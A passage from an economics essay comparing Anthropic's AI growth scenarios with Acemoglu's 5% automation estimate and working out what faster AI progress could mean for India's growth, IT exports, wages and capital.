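The calculation starts from the formula Acemoglu used. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of all work (30% × 40%), which raises total factor productivity by about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, nearly three times as much, whereas the OECD economists multiply their productivity gain by only 1.5. Much of the difference comes from automation, which leads firms to invest in machines and frees workers to produce something else. Setting the automated share to zero in the model's equations, with the other assumptions unchanged, cuts the GDP gain to a little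 under 5%.

This complicates Orlik's view that India's gain would reach 0.9 points if AI mainly augments workers. In Anthropic's model, automation raises GDP more than augmentation does if most displaced workers find new jobs and investors supply enough capital, neither of which is assured in India.

The extreme scenario isn't an upper limit. AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, and Korinek and colleagues say the true effect is probably larger. They also leave out the possibility that faster research leads to better AI. But the model also omits financial crises and the fall in spending that mass layoffs could cause.

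Anthropic profits when people expect great things from AI, but it has been fairly open about disagreement. Its *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from outside economists, including Acemoglu, who commented on a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some also doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

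### Acemoglu's 5%

In 2024, Acemoglu predicted that AI would replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He defended the estimate in a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). The estimate returned to the news in October, probably because Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited it in a 6 October post, reported in IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026).

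The headline of Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* (2026) refers to 5% of jobs "changing", which is different from AI replacing 5% of the work. AI could replace that much work while changing a large share of jobs.

The 5% is essentially the 4.6% from his 2024 calculation. He estimated that AI could automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20% of American work, and that firms would automate roughly a quarter of them within ten years. He expected GDP to rise by about 1.5% over the decade.

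He gives several reasons why the rest would take longer:

- complex office work needs judgement and social skills that AI will be slow to acquire;
- physical work has to wait for more flexible robots;
- people won't accept AI in full charge of air traffic control, psychotherapy or a company;
- firms have to reorganise before they benefit, and those that try to automate whole jobs too early will waste time.

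His main example is speech recognition, which he has relied on since he injured his arms in 1997. The software was already about 95% accurate then, but he finds today's PC versions only slightly better than those of 2000. Even at a 1% error rate, a mistake can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to check every message.

That example is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, much of the blame lies with corporate failures, including a fraud at the firm that bought the leading product. Several rich companies now compete to improve AI, so one bankruptcy is unlikely to hold it back for twenty years.

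Acemoglu calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a post that Gans (2026) republished in October in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. But he told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in almost all cognitive work), and he doubts that it is near.

### Which assumptions fit the evidence so far?

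Anthropic's modest scenario has a GDP gain of 1.6% by 2030, about as much as Acemoglu expected by 2034. AI automates 2% of American work by 2030 in that scenario, 9% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one.

Current use is consistent with AI automating 5% of work over Acemoglu's decade. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of American work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Data on how people use Claude suggest that between half and three-quarters of this use is automation, so AI was automating roughly 0.7 to 1% of work. That was two years into the decade, when equal yearly increases towards 5% would have reached 1%. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so being near that pace this early suggests that the final figure will be higher than 5%.

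Acemoglu also acknowledges that AI models have improved much faster than he expected, which makes the 20% look too low. If AI could do 40% of American work and firms still automated only a quarter of that, they would automate 10% of all American work.

Software is the clearest problem for his forecast. Programming is complex cognitive work, which he expected AI to take on later, and he still stresses the time engineers spend correcting AI's code. Yet Anthropic finds that most of the leading uses of Claude involve coding. When businesses build Claude into their own software, about three-quarters of the use looks like automation, in which someone hands over a task and Claude carries it out.

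The extreme scenario assumes that this kind of delegation becomes normal in all cognitive work. That is a big step from software, where an AI agent can run a program to see whether it works. It can't test a hiring decision or a legal opinion in the same way.

Adoption would also have to be extraordinarily fast. AI's share of American work would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year to rise from 1.4% to 30% by 2030. It would have to multiply by about 1.8 a year in the substantial scenario and by 1.3 to 1.4 a year in the modest one.

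Better models alone won't guarantee that the range goes out of date. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will start improving itself, but he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Korinek agrees that adoption is essential, and told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

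Acemoglu's 5% now looks more likely to be too low than too high. The evidence doesn't yet favor any of the three Anthropic scenarios over the others, because they start from the same 2026 data and diverge mostly after 2027.

### What faster progress would mean for India

A rough adjustment shows which scenario Bloomberg's range resembles. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of American workers, while the jobs exposed to AI in South Asia account for 42% of wages, about two-thirds as much. On the World Bank's measures, Indian firms' AI adoption is between 32% and 55% of the American level. Multiplying these gives India 21 to 37% of the American gain. Spread over four years, that comes to:

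- about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year in the modest scenario;
- 0.4 to 0.8 points in the substantial scenario;
- 1.7 to 3.0 points in the extreme scenario.

Bloomberg's range of 0.4 to 0.9 is therefore close to what India might gain if AI had a substantial effect in the United States. If AI advanced as fast as in the extreme scenario, the range could be much too low. This adjustment is crude, though, and assumes that India keeps its exports and attracts investment as easily as America does.

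India could gain more than the estimated range if AI supplies expertise that people can't get now. Suppose a small manufacturer can't afford the 20,000 rupees a customs specialist would charge, and so never exports. If AI gives reliable advice for 500 rupees, and the firm wins an order that adds 100,000 rupees to its output, GDP rises even though AI replaced no workers. Task-based estimates miss such gains. The firm still needs a working road to the port, so better advice would help most where the other obstacles are small.

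Lost exports are the most obvious risk. AI automates about 14% of American cognitive work in the substantial scenario and 43% in the extreme one. If foreign clients cut their orders for Indian IT services by the same percentages, India would lose about $32 billion or $97 billion of exports a year, equal to 0.8% or 2.5% of its GDP. Over four years, that would take 0.2 or 0.6 percentage points off annual growth, cancelling between a fifth and almost half of the gains above. Extra orders from clients would reduce the loss.

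American workers would also become cheaper to hire. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and nearly a fifth of those workers are unemployed. An engineer who would have cost $150,000 would cost about $133,000, so a client would save less by hiring in India.

Indian office workers would probably suffer more from lower pay than from long unemployment, because few can afford to wait for a better job. In a version of the extreme scenario where wages adjust immediately, American cognitive workers' pay falls 42% below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. Manual workers' pay rises sharply in the model because they become scarce. A sharp rise is less likely in India, where millions of farm workers could take manual jobs.

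India's difficulty in attracting capital could shrink the GDP gain and lower wages. When Korinek and colleagues assume that investors respond less to higher returns, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage is 9% below its path without AI instead of 10% above it. If investors supply as much capital as the economy needs at an unchanged return, the average wage is 30% higher. India would be close to that case only if it could borrow freely from abroad.

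Foreign companies could also take much of the profit. Payments for AI that runs abroad are imports, but local data centres would only partly solve the problem. Suppose an Indian bank pays an American company 30 million rupees a year for AI that runs in the company's own data centre in Mumbai. Much of that counts towards India's GDP, but the profit belongs to foreign shareholders, so GDP would overstate what Indians had gained. Competition between AI companies would help by lowering the price the bank pays.

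Ownership also determines who can compensate workers who lose out. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, the United States could restore cognitive workers' lost income with transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly a third of the economy's gain. India's government would find it much harder to pay for similar support if most AI profits went to companies and shareholders abroad.
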